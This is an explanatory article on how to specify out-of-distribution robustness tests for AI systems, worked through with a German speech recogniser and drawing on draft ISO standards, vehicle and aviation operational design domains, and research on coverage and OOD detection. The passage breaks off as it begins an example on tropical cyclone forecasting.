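# Specifying out-of-distribution robustness: alternate domains and criteria for atypical circumstances

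## What out-of-distribution robustness is and what must be specified

Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well an AI system maintains its performance on inputs or under conditions it was not designed for. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes which values can occur and how often. Engineers care about OOD robustness because users seldom keep to the conditions the designers had in mind. Before measuring it, testers need a written specification of which other inputs and conditions the test covers. That choice determines what data they need, how they can test and what they can conclude.

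Suppose a company builds a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. This example comes from ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The recogniser's performance is the share of words it transcribes correctly, which is 94 per cent on ordinary recordings from Germany. This figure and all later figures for the recogniser are illustrative.

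A *domain* is a set of possible inputs and conditions, defined by stated attributes, together with how often each kind occurs. For the recogniser, the attributes might be the variety of German, the speaker's age, the microphone and the level of background noise. The *intended domain* is the one for which the company designed the system and in which it measured the 94 per cent. An *alternate domain* is a different, named domain that the company picks for a robustness assessment. One example is Austrian German, which differs from the German of Germany in vocabulary and pronunciation. Testing on it lets users in Austria know what to expect, which is the reason ISO gives for running such a test, but does not guarantee that the recogniser suits Austria. The company may pick one alternate domain or several, such as Austrian and Swiss German. It may also aim at every form of German outside the intended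 domain, including those spoken in the German-speaking communities of Belgium and Luxembourg.

An *atypical circumstance* is a condition that departs from what is normal for the intended domain, such as loud background noise in a speech recording. A *criterion* is a written rule for deciding whether a given recording counts as one. An example is "speech at a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 decibels", which means the speech has less than about three times the power of the noise. "Poor audio" is too vague to serve as a criterion, because two engineers could sort the same recordings differently.

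Atypical circumstances can fall inside or outside the intended domain. *In-domain robustness* is how well performance holds under rare or difficult conditions inside it. ISO's examples are distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone, a corrupted file and borrowed words, such as an English technical term that may be accepted in German but still looks and sounds unlike most German words. OOD robustness concerns inputs or conditions that are outside the intended domain or distributed differently from it. The 5-decibel criterion can therefore apply to either kind of robustness. If the company designed its recogniser for phones in the street, noisy speech belongs to the intended domain, and the test measures in-domain robustness. If it designed the recogniser for headsets in a quiet office, the same recordings fall outside the domain, and the test measures OOD robustness.

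The phrase "distributed differently" covers a case that is easy to overlook. ISO describes a recogniser whose intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers, and which then operates where 80 per cent of the speakers are men. Nothing in the new setting is of a new kind. Performance can change all the same, because overall performance is a weighted average,

$P = w_m p_m + w_f p_f$

where $w_m$ and $w_f$ are the shares of male and female speech and $p_m$ and $p_f$ the performance on each. Let the recogniser get 92 per cent of words right for men and 96 for women. With equal shares, $P$ is 94 per cent; with 80 per cent men it is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 96 = 92.8. The recogniser has lost 1.2 points without doing worse on anybody, and with women in the majority it would have gained. The company can work out a loss of this sort at a desk, from the two group figures and the new shares, as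 long as performance within each group stays put. For Austrian German it has to go and get recordings.

### Why "robust to unusual inputs" cannot be tested

No test could support or refute a company's simpler claim that its recogniser is "robust to unusual inputs", because testers would not know which recordings to collect. They might measure 91 per cent on mild Viennese speech and 55 per cent on broad Swiss dialect, and they could produce any figure in between by mixing the two. If a customer complained of a failure, the company could reply that it had not meant inputs as unusual as those. ISO's draft gives a general definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which has the same defect if taken literally.

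Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a usable robustness claim must specify what should stay stable (the "robustness of what") and which changes the system should withstand (the "robustness to what").

A robustness specification must include the measure of performance that should stay stable, because the right measure depends on how the system is used. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects harmless videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it also blocks many good ones. The shop may care more about recall, the share of actual shoplifters that the system flags, and accept some false alarms. If the video filter kept its recall under new conditions but lost its precision, it would let through more of the harmful videos it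 was meant to block. Similarly, the recogniser's share of correct words could hold steady on Austrian speech while it got most place names wrong, and those are the words a taxi firm most needs.

Tamponi and colleagues reject "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague, because a model may cope well with different distributions within one field of application and fail entirely on inputs from an unrelated one. Which changes a model should withstand depends on its use. Protection against deliberately manipulated inputs is vital for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues build on a scheme by Freiesleben and Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. Filling in all four makes the company's claim worth testing, because it could then turn out to be false. For example,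 the company might claim that on telephone calls (domain), the share of correct words (target) falls by no more than 10 points (tolerance) when the callers speak Austrian German (modifier).

This argument rests on concepts and examples rather than experiments, but it hardly needs experiments. The more serious worry is that a precise claim, such as one about Austrian German, covers only what it names, and the most harmful inputs may be ones nobody thought to name. ISO's draft offers a partial answer. Besides starting from the intended domain and identifying conditions that could cause the system problems, an organisation can collect failures from real use and add the new categories they reveal. Collecting failures helps with later failures of the same kind, but not with the first one.

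### What the draft standard requires

Under ISO's draft, an organisation that assesses robustness by statistical methods must define and document:

- the intended domain of the system, with its relevant attributes;
- whether the assessment concerns in-domain or OOD robustness. For in-domain robustness the organisation must define its criteria for atypical circumstances. For OOD robustness it has a choice: it either identifies one or more alternate domains or defines criteria for atypical circumstances;
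- where the assessment method needs it, the behaviour that it expects of the system under a *perturbation*, which is a defined change to an input or condition, such as added noise.

The last item is conditional because some methods only compare performance scores, and for those the correct transcripts in the test data already specify the expected output. Other methods check each output against a rule, which someone has to write.

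ISO describes several forms that such a rule can take. *Stability* means that the output does not change under the perturbation, so the transcript stays the same when a tester adds hiss to the recording. *Sensitivity* means that the output may change only within a set limit. For example, the recogniser's confidence in a word might fall by no more than a tenth. *Reachability* is about whether a system that acts repeatedly in an environment can end up in particular states, such as a voice-controlled wheelchair reaching the top of the stairs. The draft also lists *relevance*, which is about whether the right parts of an input influenced the output. People have to judge this separately for each input.

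The choice is not always obvious, even for a recogniser. Austrians call January *Jänner*, while Germans call it *Januar*. If an Austrian caller says *Jänner*, it is defensible for the transcript to keep that word or to use *Januar*, which a reader in Germany expects. Until the company decides which it wants, its testers cannot mark the transcript right or wrong.

These duties are not yet part of a published standard. They come from a Draft International Standard (DIS), a text on which ISO's national members vote. The draft is dated 8 December 2025 and carries a warning that it may change without notice, so the final text may word the duties differently. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's project page, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, and ISO's own project list still has the draft at that stage, number 40.60. Shortly before the draft's date, Tamponi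 and colleagues doubted that one general standard could supply enough detail for every use, and the final text may not resolve that complaint. The draft leaves the detail to the organisation, which is probably unavoidable in a document meant for every kind of neural network, but it means two companies could specify the same recogniser in very different ways.

Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but it sets no metrics or thresholds. Recital 75, reproduced in AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, mentions mechanisms that safely stop a system when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A provider can hardly build such a mechanism without first defining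 the boundaries. These duties would probably cover a speech recogniser inside a system that ranks job applicants, but ordinarily not a plain dictation program. In July 2026 the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", changed the timetable. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Missing standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official "harmonised" standard complies with the matching requirement, but by October 2026 only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. Robustness and accuracy at first shared a draft standard, on which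 comments closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). Robustness now has a separate part. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, lists "Part 5: Robustness" as starting on 4 August 2026.

### Four meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for quite different things. On one standard definition, data are OOD when their distribution differs from the original one. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), criticise this "difference-in-distribution" view because people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. This could easily happen, since almost any two collections of recordings differ in distribution somehow. Farquhar and Gal instead separate four meanings, and examples from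 other work fit them reasonably well.

A *transformed distribution* is an altered version of the original data. A *related distribution* is data from a different source for the same task. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, uses pictures altered with blur, noise, snow or changed brightness, each at the highest of five strengths. The equivalent for the speech recogniser is recordings from Germany with street noise added. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives medical images from other hospitals' machines and speech in other accents as examples of related distributions. Austrian German is also a related distribution.

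*Complement distributions* contain what the original distribution excludes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the examples of foxes, ducks, humans and houses. For the recogniser, examples could be Turkish or birdsong. *Synthetic distributions* are most naturally understood as computer-generated data. *Expecting The Unexpected* includes pictures from two kinds of image generator, and the recogniser might receive the output of a text-to-speech program.

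The differences change what counts as a good result. For noisy German and Austrian German, a correct transcript exists, so testers can count the words the recogniser gets right. For Turkish, there is no correct German transcript, so the best the system can do is decline to produce one. Declining requires *OOD detection*, which means recognising that an input lies outside the intended domain so that the system can refuse it or hand over to a person. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* distinguishes detecting such data from generalising to them, which means performing well on them. ISO's draft allows for both. Where the plan is to hand difficult cases to an operator, the assessment can examine how well the system detects them.

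Detection scores also need to specify which OOD inputs they were measured on. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* distinguishes near OOD samples, which lie close to the training data and are hard to tell from it, from far OOD samples, which are very easy to detect. A recogniser that flags every Turkish call may pass every Austrian one as normal, so a 99 per cent detection rate measured on Turkish calls doesn't show how well it detects Austrian ones.

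### Where the draft is ambiguous

ISO's draft is inconsistent about whether differently distributed data count as OOD. Its general clause classifies them as OOD, with the 80 per cent male speakers as the example. But its passage on distribution shift, which is about how well a model generalises to data from a statistically different distribution, is under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment", and there is no matching heading for OOD assessment. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft and still report the test with 80 per cent men differently, one as OOD and the other as in-domain.

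Part of the explanation may be that the two passages compare the data with different things. The draft defines OOD robustness relative to the intended domain, but distribution shift relative to the training data. Suppose the recogniser's intended domain includes adults of every age, but nine in ten training recordings come from people under 40. Speakers over 70 are then a marked shift from the training data but still inside the intended domain, so the in-domain heading is right for them. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also defines OOD relative to the training set, so it counts a dog breed missing from the training pictures as OOD, even if the makers wanted a classifier for all dogs.

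This reading does not fully justify the heading, because the draft's causes of distribution shift include changes in the system's operating environment, and some of those changes will take the system outside its intended domain. An organisation can resolve this for itself by stating which comparison it makes and including the proportions in its description of the intended domain. If the description specifies equal numbers of men and women, a setting with 80 per cent men falls outside the domain, and a test there is a test of OOD robustness. If the description mentions both sexes but gives no proportions, the same setting falls inside the domain, and the organisation has no normal mix to compare it with.

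## Fixing the boundary of the intended domain

The company has to write down its intended domain before it picks an alternate domain or a criterion, because both depend on what counts as outside the intended domain. For example, people on both sides of the border between Bavaria and Austria speak closely related dialects, so "German as people speak it in Germany" doesn't settle whether a farmer from Passau with a broad accent belongs to the domain. Suppose broad dialect makes up a tenth of the speech in Germany, and the recogniser gets 76 per cent of words right on it and 96 per cent on everything else. If the domain includes dialect, normal performance is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76 = 94 per cent. The *performance drop* is performance in the intended domain minus performance under the other conditions, so if the recogniser gets 88 per cent on Austrian recordings, the drop is 6 points. If the domain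 excludes dialect, normal performance is 96 per cent and the drop is 8 points. The recogniser and the Austrian recordings are the same in both cases, so a company that set the boundary after seeing the results could choose the drop it preferred to report.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the domain is "part of the claim itself", not a qualification to add afterwards. In their example, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving stops and a person takes over. Each company chose its own routes and conditions, so its disengagement rate depended on those choices as well as on the car. Crash studies that count miles driven, such as one covering 7.14 million miles by Waymo cars with no human driver, are better evidence, but they still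 need a comparison group that drove in similar places and conditions. The paper's argument is mostly logical and includes no new measurements. It applies equally to the recogniser, because the 94 per cent is an average and depends on the population it is taken over.

### Attributes, ranges and shares

A usable description of the intended domain lists the relevant attributes and the ranges or categories of each that count as inside the domain. It also lists the combinations the company excludes and how often it expects each kind of input. The table gives such a description for the recogniser, with illustrative figures.

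| Attribute | Inside the domain (expected share) | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's region, by primary school | northern (35%), central (35%) or southern Germany (30%) | any other country |
| Channel | smartphone (60%), headset (30%), landline (10%) | car and conference-room microphones |
| Noise level, as signal-to-noise ratio | 20 dB or more (60%), 10 to under 20 dB (30%), 5 to under 10 dB (10%) | under 5 dB |
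| Age | 18–39 (45%), 40–69 (45%), 70 or over (10%) | under 18 |
| Topic | everyday messages (60%), office dictation (40%) | medical and legal dictation |

*Excluded combination: landline calls under 10 dB.*

The company excludes noisy landline calls because telephone lines already cut off the high frequencies that help a listener tell "f" from "s". It accepts either noise or a landline alone. The primary-school rule is crude, but two people applying it will classify speakers the same way. It includes the farmer from Passau, who speaks dialect, and excludes a Viennese who moved to Berlin at 30.

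The table gives shares for one attribute at a time, so it doesn't show how often attributes occur together. A tenth of speakers are 70 or over, and 40 per cent of recordings are office dictation. If age and topic were unrelated, 4 per cent of recordings would be office dictation by people aged 70 or over. The real share is probably much lower, because most people that age have retired, but any share from 0 to 10 per cent would be consistent with the table. Where a combination affects performance, the company should state its share separately.

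### How road vehicles and aviation do it

Engineers of cars and aircraft put this kind of description into an *operational design domain* (ODD), which lists the operating conditions they design a system for, with their ranges. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, sets out how to write one for automated driving. It sorts attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). Developers then include or exclude values, or attach conditions to them. For example, they might allow a car to drive at up to 70 km/h on dry roads but only 40 km/h in rain.

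Boundaries must be objective, so a developer whose car handles only light rain would write "under 2.5 mm/h". ISO also treats a broad attribute as including everything under it when the details are left unstated. A developer who writes only "rainfall" has therefore promised that the car can drive through a cloudburst. Likewise, "smartphone" in the recogniser's table covers a phone on loudspeaker in an echoing kitchen, which the company may not have meant to promise.

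The standard separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the set of conditions in the place where people will use the system. A taxi firm in Munich that buys the recogniser will get calls from Austrian visitors whether or not the table covers them. ISO expects the target domain to contain conditions that no ODD lists, so an automated car needs a fallback for when it leaves its ODD. Tests should cover driving inside the boundary, crossing it, and starting outside it, where automated driving should not switch on.

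An ODD written in ordinary prose is hard to check against thousands of test cases. ASAM (2025), a standards association for the vehicle industry, published *OpenODD* as a common format that both people and software can read, for instance as a spreadsheet. The format does not help if the entries are vague. Barzamini and colleagues (2025) found in *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* that existing definitions are often too ambiguous to show whether a dataset contains the listed conditions. They built an AI tool that refines the definitions and then looks for the conditions in driving data. It classified lane markings with up to 96.8 per cent accuracy and road users with up to 97.8 per cent. That is accurate enough to find large gaps, but the tool could miscount rare conditions.

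Aviation and the car industry use "ODD" differently, so a supplier to both could easily deliver the wrong document. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), uses "operational domain" for the conditions under which the whole system should work, and "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the part that contains the machine-learning model. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that carmakers use "ODD" for roughly what EASA calls an operational domain.

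EASA's ODD must give distributions as well as ranges, and record where the range of one attribute depends on the value of another. Engineers can add attributes that matter only to the model, such as camera blur caused by vibration or the sensitivity of a microphone. The ODD's ranges may be narrower than those of the whole system, for example if the model handles less severe weather than the aircraft does. In exceptional cases they may be wider, when the extra data improve the model. For example, the recogniser's developers might train it on speech down to 0 dB while the company promises performance only down to 5 dB.

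In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues (2023) contrast this deliberate emphasis on data with the scenario-based approach used for road vehicles, where developers build the ODD around driving situations. The aviation approach suits a speech recogniser better, since most of what can go wrong is a property of a recording rather than a sequence of events. EASA's guidance is still provisional. The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026, *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*).

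### Showing that data cover the domain

Once the boundary exists, the company can check whether its test data fill the space inside. EASA expects test data to cover the whole ODD and suggests dividing it into small boxes, one for each combination of values, and counting the data points in each. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turned this suggestion into a procedure at the German Aerospace Center:

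1. Group attributes that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, as long as this hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Work out how the remaining attributes depend on each other. Physics settles some of these dependencies exactly, and engineers have to estimate others from data.
3. Remove combinations that cannot occur or pose no danger.
4. Divide each attribute into intervals, called bins, with narrower bins where the attribute matters more for safety.
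5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test case, and list the empty ones.

Coverage is the number of filled combinations divided by the number that remain after step 3. Stefani and colleagues require 100 per cent coverage.

They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to change their climb or descent to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five attributes: the height difference between the aircraft (100 bins), their two vertical speeds (32 bins each), the time until they are closest (60 bins) and the system's previous advice (9 values). Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 combinations. The researchers then fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000.

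Physics reduced the number further. A near-collision in this study means a height difference under 100 feet, and the pilot's own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest height difference in feet that can still end in a near-collision is therefore

$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD. With six seconds left, for example, the researchers could drop every combination above 420 feet. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

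The researchers had 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier projects. These rows filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 per cent. Before the researchers applied the physical constraints, the rows filled 6,455 of 192,000, or 3.36 per cent. Low coverage was expected because nobody had designed the old simulations for it, but the result shows that a large dataset can still cover little of the domain. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

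The larger reduction in this study came from setting aside two attributes, and the smaller one from physical constraints. Covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave encounters with a climbing or descending intruder untested, although the original operational design domain (ODD) includes them. Stefani and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and explain how to extend the height limit to such encounters. A regulator reading "100 per cent coverage" would still need to ask which ODD the percentage refers to.

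The recogniser's table gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 combinations, of which the landline exclusion removes 18. The company could cover the remaining 144 with one recording each, but it would still know almost nothing about how well the recogniser performs in any of them. Stefani and colleagues make the same point about their own measure: a filled bin shows only that someone tested there, and the system may still have answered wrongly. Their method also leaves out purely categorical attributes, which for the recogniser are region, channel and topic. Categories are easy to count, but it is hard to decide whether "southern Germany" is one category or ten.

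### The intended domain and the training data

The intended domain can differ from what the training data contain. EASA's glossary calls data outside an ODD range "outliers" and data from a different distribution than the training set "out of distribution". Data can be one, the other, both or neither, which gives four cases.

| | Common in training | Rare or missing in training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the intended domain | A 30-year-old from Hamburg on a smartphone: normal performance | An 80-year-old from Dresden on a landline: a data gap |
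| Outside the intended domain | An Austrian newsreader: possibly handled well, but with no promise | A speaker of broad Swiss dialect: unfamiliar, and with no promise |

Recordings like the one from Hamburg should count most when measuring normal performance, because they make up most of the intended domain. If the recogniser fails on the caller from Dresden, the product has a defect, because the company promised to serve people over 70. The company can collect more recordings of older callers, or narrow the domain and tell its customers. A test on older callers measures in-domain robustness.

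The Austrian newsreader could be in the training data because the company bought a broadcast archive. Suppose the recogniser then gets 93 per cent of words right on Austrian news. This counts as an OOD result under ISO's draft, and it suggests that the recogniser will work well for Austrian users who speak like newsreaders, but it is weak evidence that it can handle varieties absent from its training data. The company should report that Austrian speech was in the training data and make sure that none of the test recordings were. Swiss dialect gives better evidence about unfamiliar speech, whether the company tests transcription or detection.

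A company that builds on another supplier's model may not know what the training data contained. In that case, it can still tell whether an input falls inside the intended domain (the rows of the table), but not whether the training data covered it (the columns). This is a practical reason to define "outside" by the intended domain.

### Whether people can describe a network's domain

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024), object to fixing the boundary in this way. A conventional machine may have a safe temperature range, and a simple sensor can show when the machine leaves it. Its human operator also understands the conditions much as its designers do. Neither is true of a neural network, which works on arrays of numbers and has no grasp of the context. Their examples include street art on a building that an image recogniser labelled as a bus, and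 the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that a more detailed ODD and more tests of unusual cases cover a few more situations and can create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it works, and use the gaps they find to design safeguards and better detectors.

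The obvious reply is that only the human description can serve as the boundary. A city council can put "rain under 2.5 mm/h" into a contract, and an insurer can check it. The speech company can recruit 200 people over 70 from Saxony, but it cannot recruit people whose voices fall in some region of a network's internal representation. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that this region may also move each time the developers retrain the model. Their procedure starts from the human-defined domain, and they are unsure how feasible the interrogation would be.

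This reply works for the boundary but not for what lies inside it. A network may not perform equally well on all the recordings in one of the 144 combinations. The recogniser might do well on southern German smartphone speech in general but badly whenever the room echoes, and a coverage figure would not show this because echo is not in the table. Stefani and colleagues concede that covering the inputs does not ensure even coverage of what the model has learned. The conditions people find hard, such as fog for a driver, may also differ from those in which a network performs badly. It is sensible for people to set the boundary and for testers to use the model itself to search for failures within it. If echo turns out to matter, the company adds it to the table as a sixth attribute.

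### Keeping the boundary up to date

Adding an attribute changes the domain, so the description needs a date and a version number, and each test result should include the version used. The company also has to check whether real inputs still match the description. EASA wants developers to build in monitoring of the range and distribution of inputs, and to record the results so they can look for drift from the original assumptions. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of the intended domain lie and how they will detect drift.

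Software can check whether each input falls within a range, for example by estimating a recording's signal-to-noise ratio and flagging anything under 5 dB. For cars, ISO wants the system to predict that it is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD) early enough to slow down, hand over to a person or bring the car to a safe state. A speech recogniser could similarly warn a caller walking towards a busy road that the noise may soon be too high.

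A change in distribution can be detected only across many inputs. The company expects a tenth of its speakers to be 70 or over, so a random sample of 400 recordings should contain about 40 from speakers in that age group, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 6$. If the company finds 70 such recordings, the mix of ages has almost certainly changed, even though every recording in the sample is inside the permitted ranges. Age is harder to monitor than noise, because the company has to ask users their age or guess it from their voices.

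Sometimes the right response to drift is to move the boundary. Suppose so many Austrians use the recogniser that version 2 of the domain includes Austrian speech, as a tenth of the expected total. Austrian recordings now count towards normal performance, which falls from 94 per cent to 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 88 = 93.4 per cent. Without the version numbers, a customer comparing the two figures would conclude that the recogniser had got worse.

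## Choosing between alternate domains and criteria

Once the boundary is fixed, the company has to decide how to describe what lies beyond it. Under ISO's draft, it can choose between alternate domains and criteria. The draft's only further guidance is that a list of alternate domains may describe the perturbations well enough for testers, or may need more detail. The company should base its choice on the decision that the test result has to support, because each kind of specification suits a different question.

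| Specification | Question it suits | Assumption | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternate domain (Austrian German) | How well does the recogniser work for this population? | Testers can collect a representative sample | Why performance differs, and what happens elsewhere |
| Several alternate domains (Austrian and Swiss German) | Which of these populations gets worse service? | The samples are comparable | Performance in any domain not on the list |
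| A criterion (signal-to-noise ratio under 5 dB) | How much harm does this condition do? | Testers can measure the condition and hold the rest constant | How often the condition occurs |
| Everything outside the intended domain | Does the system respond safely to whatever arrives? | Some known difference separates inside from outside | Average performance, which has no definite value here |

### Named domains

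Suppose a taxi firm in Salzburg is considering the recogniser and wants to know how many words it will get right for Austrian callers. A test on Austrian recordings measures this directly, giving 88 per cent, against 94 in the intended domain. The figure reflects everything that sets Austrian callers apart, such as vocabulary, pronunciation, place names and telephones, in roughly the proportions the firm will encounter. Because it combines all these differences, engineers can't tell from it what to fix. If the Austrians in the sample happened to use older phones, some of the six-point drop may have nothing to do with their German. The sample also has to represent the firm's callers, since recordings of two hundred students in Vienna would give a precise figure for a different population.

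A model's result on one alternate domain is a poor guide to its result on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. One model scored 96.1 per cent on the kind of data it had trained on, 86.0 per cent on one alternate dataset and 49.7 per cent on another, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Testing on only the first alternate dataset would have made the model look robust.

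They also checked whether good results on different datasets go together. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so they first removed the part of each score that performance on the original kind of data could predict. For each saved stage $t$ of training and each alternate dataset $d$, they calculated

$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t^{\text{in}})$

where $s_t^d$ is the score on the alternate dataset, $s_t^{\text{in}}$ the score on the original kind of data, and $f^d$ a fitted curve that predicts the first from the second. They then correlated these remainders between datasets. The same two datasets could show a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, with no overall pattern. The study covers a single task and fairly old models, so it doesn't prove that Swiss results are unrelated to Austrian ones. It does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to infer one from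 the other.

Testing several domains is the obvious remedy, but many researchers don't do it. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed work on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In 54 per cent of the papers, the researchers tested only one type of shift, and no two papers used the same combination of datasets. The choice of domains also matters. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found vast differences in how well popular test sets expose shortcuts, rules that give right answers for the wrong reasons.

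With several domains, the company should report each result separately, because an average would depend on which domains it had chosen.

### Criteria

A criterion suits a condition that testers can measure and that recurs in many places. Traffic noise, for example, is much the same problem in Hamburg, Vienna and Zurich. Testers can take ordinary recordings from Germany and add noise until the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 5 dB. The speakers and words stay the same, so if the speech recogniser's score falls from 94 to 80 per cent, the noise caused the drop.

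The criterion alone doesn't guarantee this. Testers could instead sort existing recordings by noise level, but the noisy ones might come mostly from people hurrying along a street, and hurried speech is harder to transcribe. Some of the 14 points would then be due to hurried speech rather than noise.

How much a drop of 14 points matters to a customer also depends on how many of its calls are that noisy. If 2 per cent are, overall performance falls by 0.02 × 14 = 0.28 points, which nobody would notice, but if 30 per cent are, it falls by 4.2 points. That share has to come from a description of the customer's own callers, so a criterion can support a decision about a domain only when combined with information about that domain.

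Some differences between speakers can be specified either as an alternate domain or as a criterion. For *CARB* (2026), a speech recognition test set, annotators rated the strength of each speaker's accent. Word error rates were roughly twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech, with ratios from 1.4 to 2.3. The German company could therefore replace "Austrian German" with "an accent that most listeners rate as heavy". This would include hard-to-recognise speakers wherever they live, such as the farmer from Passau, and exclude most Viennese newsreaders. But listeners from Munich would probably rate an Austrian accent as milder than listeners from Hamburg would, and the taxi firm in Salzburg would still not know how well the system would recognise its callers.

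### Everything outside the domain

The widest option in ISO's example is all German spoken outside Germany, which testers could at least list country by country. Inputs outside that option include Turkish, birdsong, hold music and sounds that nobody has thought of. A representative sample of these inputs would require a list of the kinds of input and a share for each, and testers have neither.

The company can still write criteria for some of these cases, such as "speech in any language other than German", or it can test OOD detection. Detection also needs assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that no method can learn, in general, to separate inputs inside the domain from those outside it using only examples from inside. This holds even when the two groups never overlap and the number of examples is unlimited.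 Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many possible boundaries, and no single rule works well for all of them.

Detection becomes easier if a gap of at least some known size $\tau$ separates inputs inside the domain from those outside it. The detector can then accept every input within distance $\tau$ of one of its examples and refuse the rest. It never accepts an outside input, and it wrongly refuses fewer inside ones as its examples fill the domain. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) likewise proves several impossibility theorems and then identifies practical conditions under which detection is learnable.

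Such a gap plausibly separates German speech from birdsong, but no such gap separates it from Austrian German, because the dialects on either side of the Bavarian border blend into each other. The company might therefore be able to support the claim "The recogniser refuses everything outside its domain" for distant inputs, but it has little hope of supporting it for near ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks partly because the benchmark data have convenient properties of this sort.

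### Crossing a domain with a criterion

The Salzburg firm's callers are Austrian, and many call from the roadside. Testing Austrian speech and road noise separately may not be enough, so the firm tests Austrian and non-Austrian speech, each with and without road noise.

| Words correct (illustrative) | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dB or more | 94% | 88% |
| Under 5 dB | 80% | 66% |

Austrian German lowers the score by 6 points and noise lowers it by 14. If the two effects added up, noisy Austrian speech would score 94 − 20 = 74 per cent. It scores 66, which is 8 points lower, and testing each condition separately could not have shown this extra loss. This may be because the recogniser makes up for unclear sounds by predicting likely words, and predicts less accurately when the words are Austrian.

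Real tests show a similar but less dramatic pattern. *PAREDA* (2026), a dataset of research discussions in several accents, includes a test with speech played at 1.5 times its normal speed. The error rate of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser rose from about 18 to 26 per cent for Australian speakers and from 10 to 15 per cent for Indian speakers. Adding the Indian increase of 5 points to the Australian starting figure would have predicted 23 per cent. Treating the Indian change as a 50 per cent increase and applying that instead would have predicted 27, which is closer, but the company can't know in advance which method will fit its own system.

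ISO's draft requires testers to examine each perturbation within the domain of use separately where possible, and also to test "meaningful combinations". Four countries crossed with five conditions already give 20 sets of recordings, so it makes sense to cross only those populations and conditions that will often occur together.

### An experiment with tropical cyclones

Weather forecasting has produced an unusually clean comparison between removing a condition from the training data everywhere and removing it from one place. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none. To simulate such events, they deleted strong storms from the training data and tested the resulting models on strong storms.

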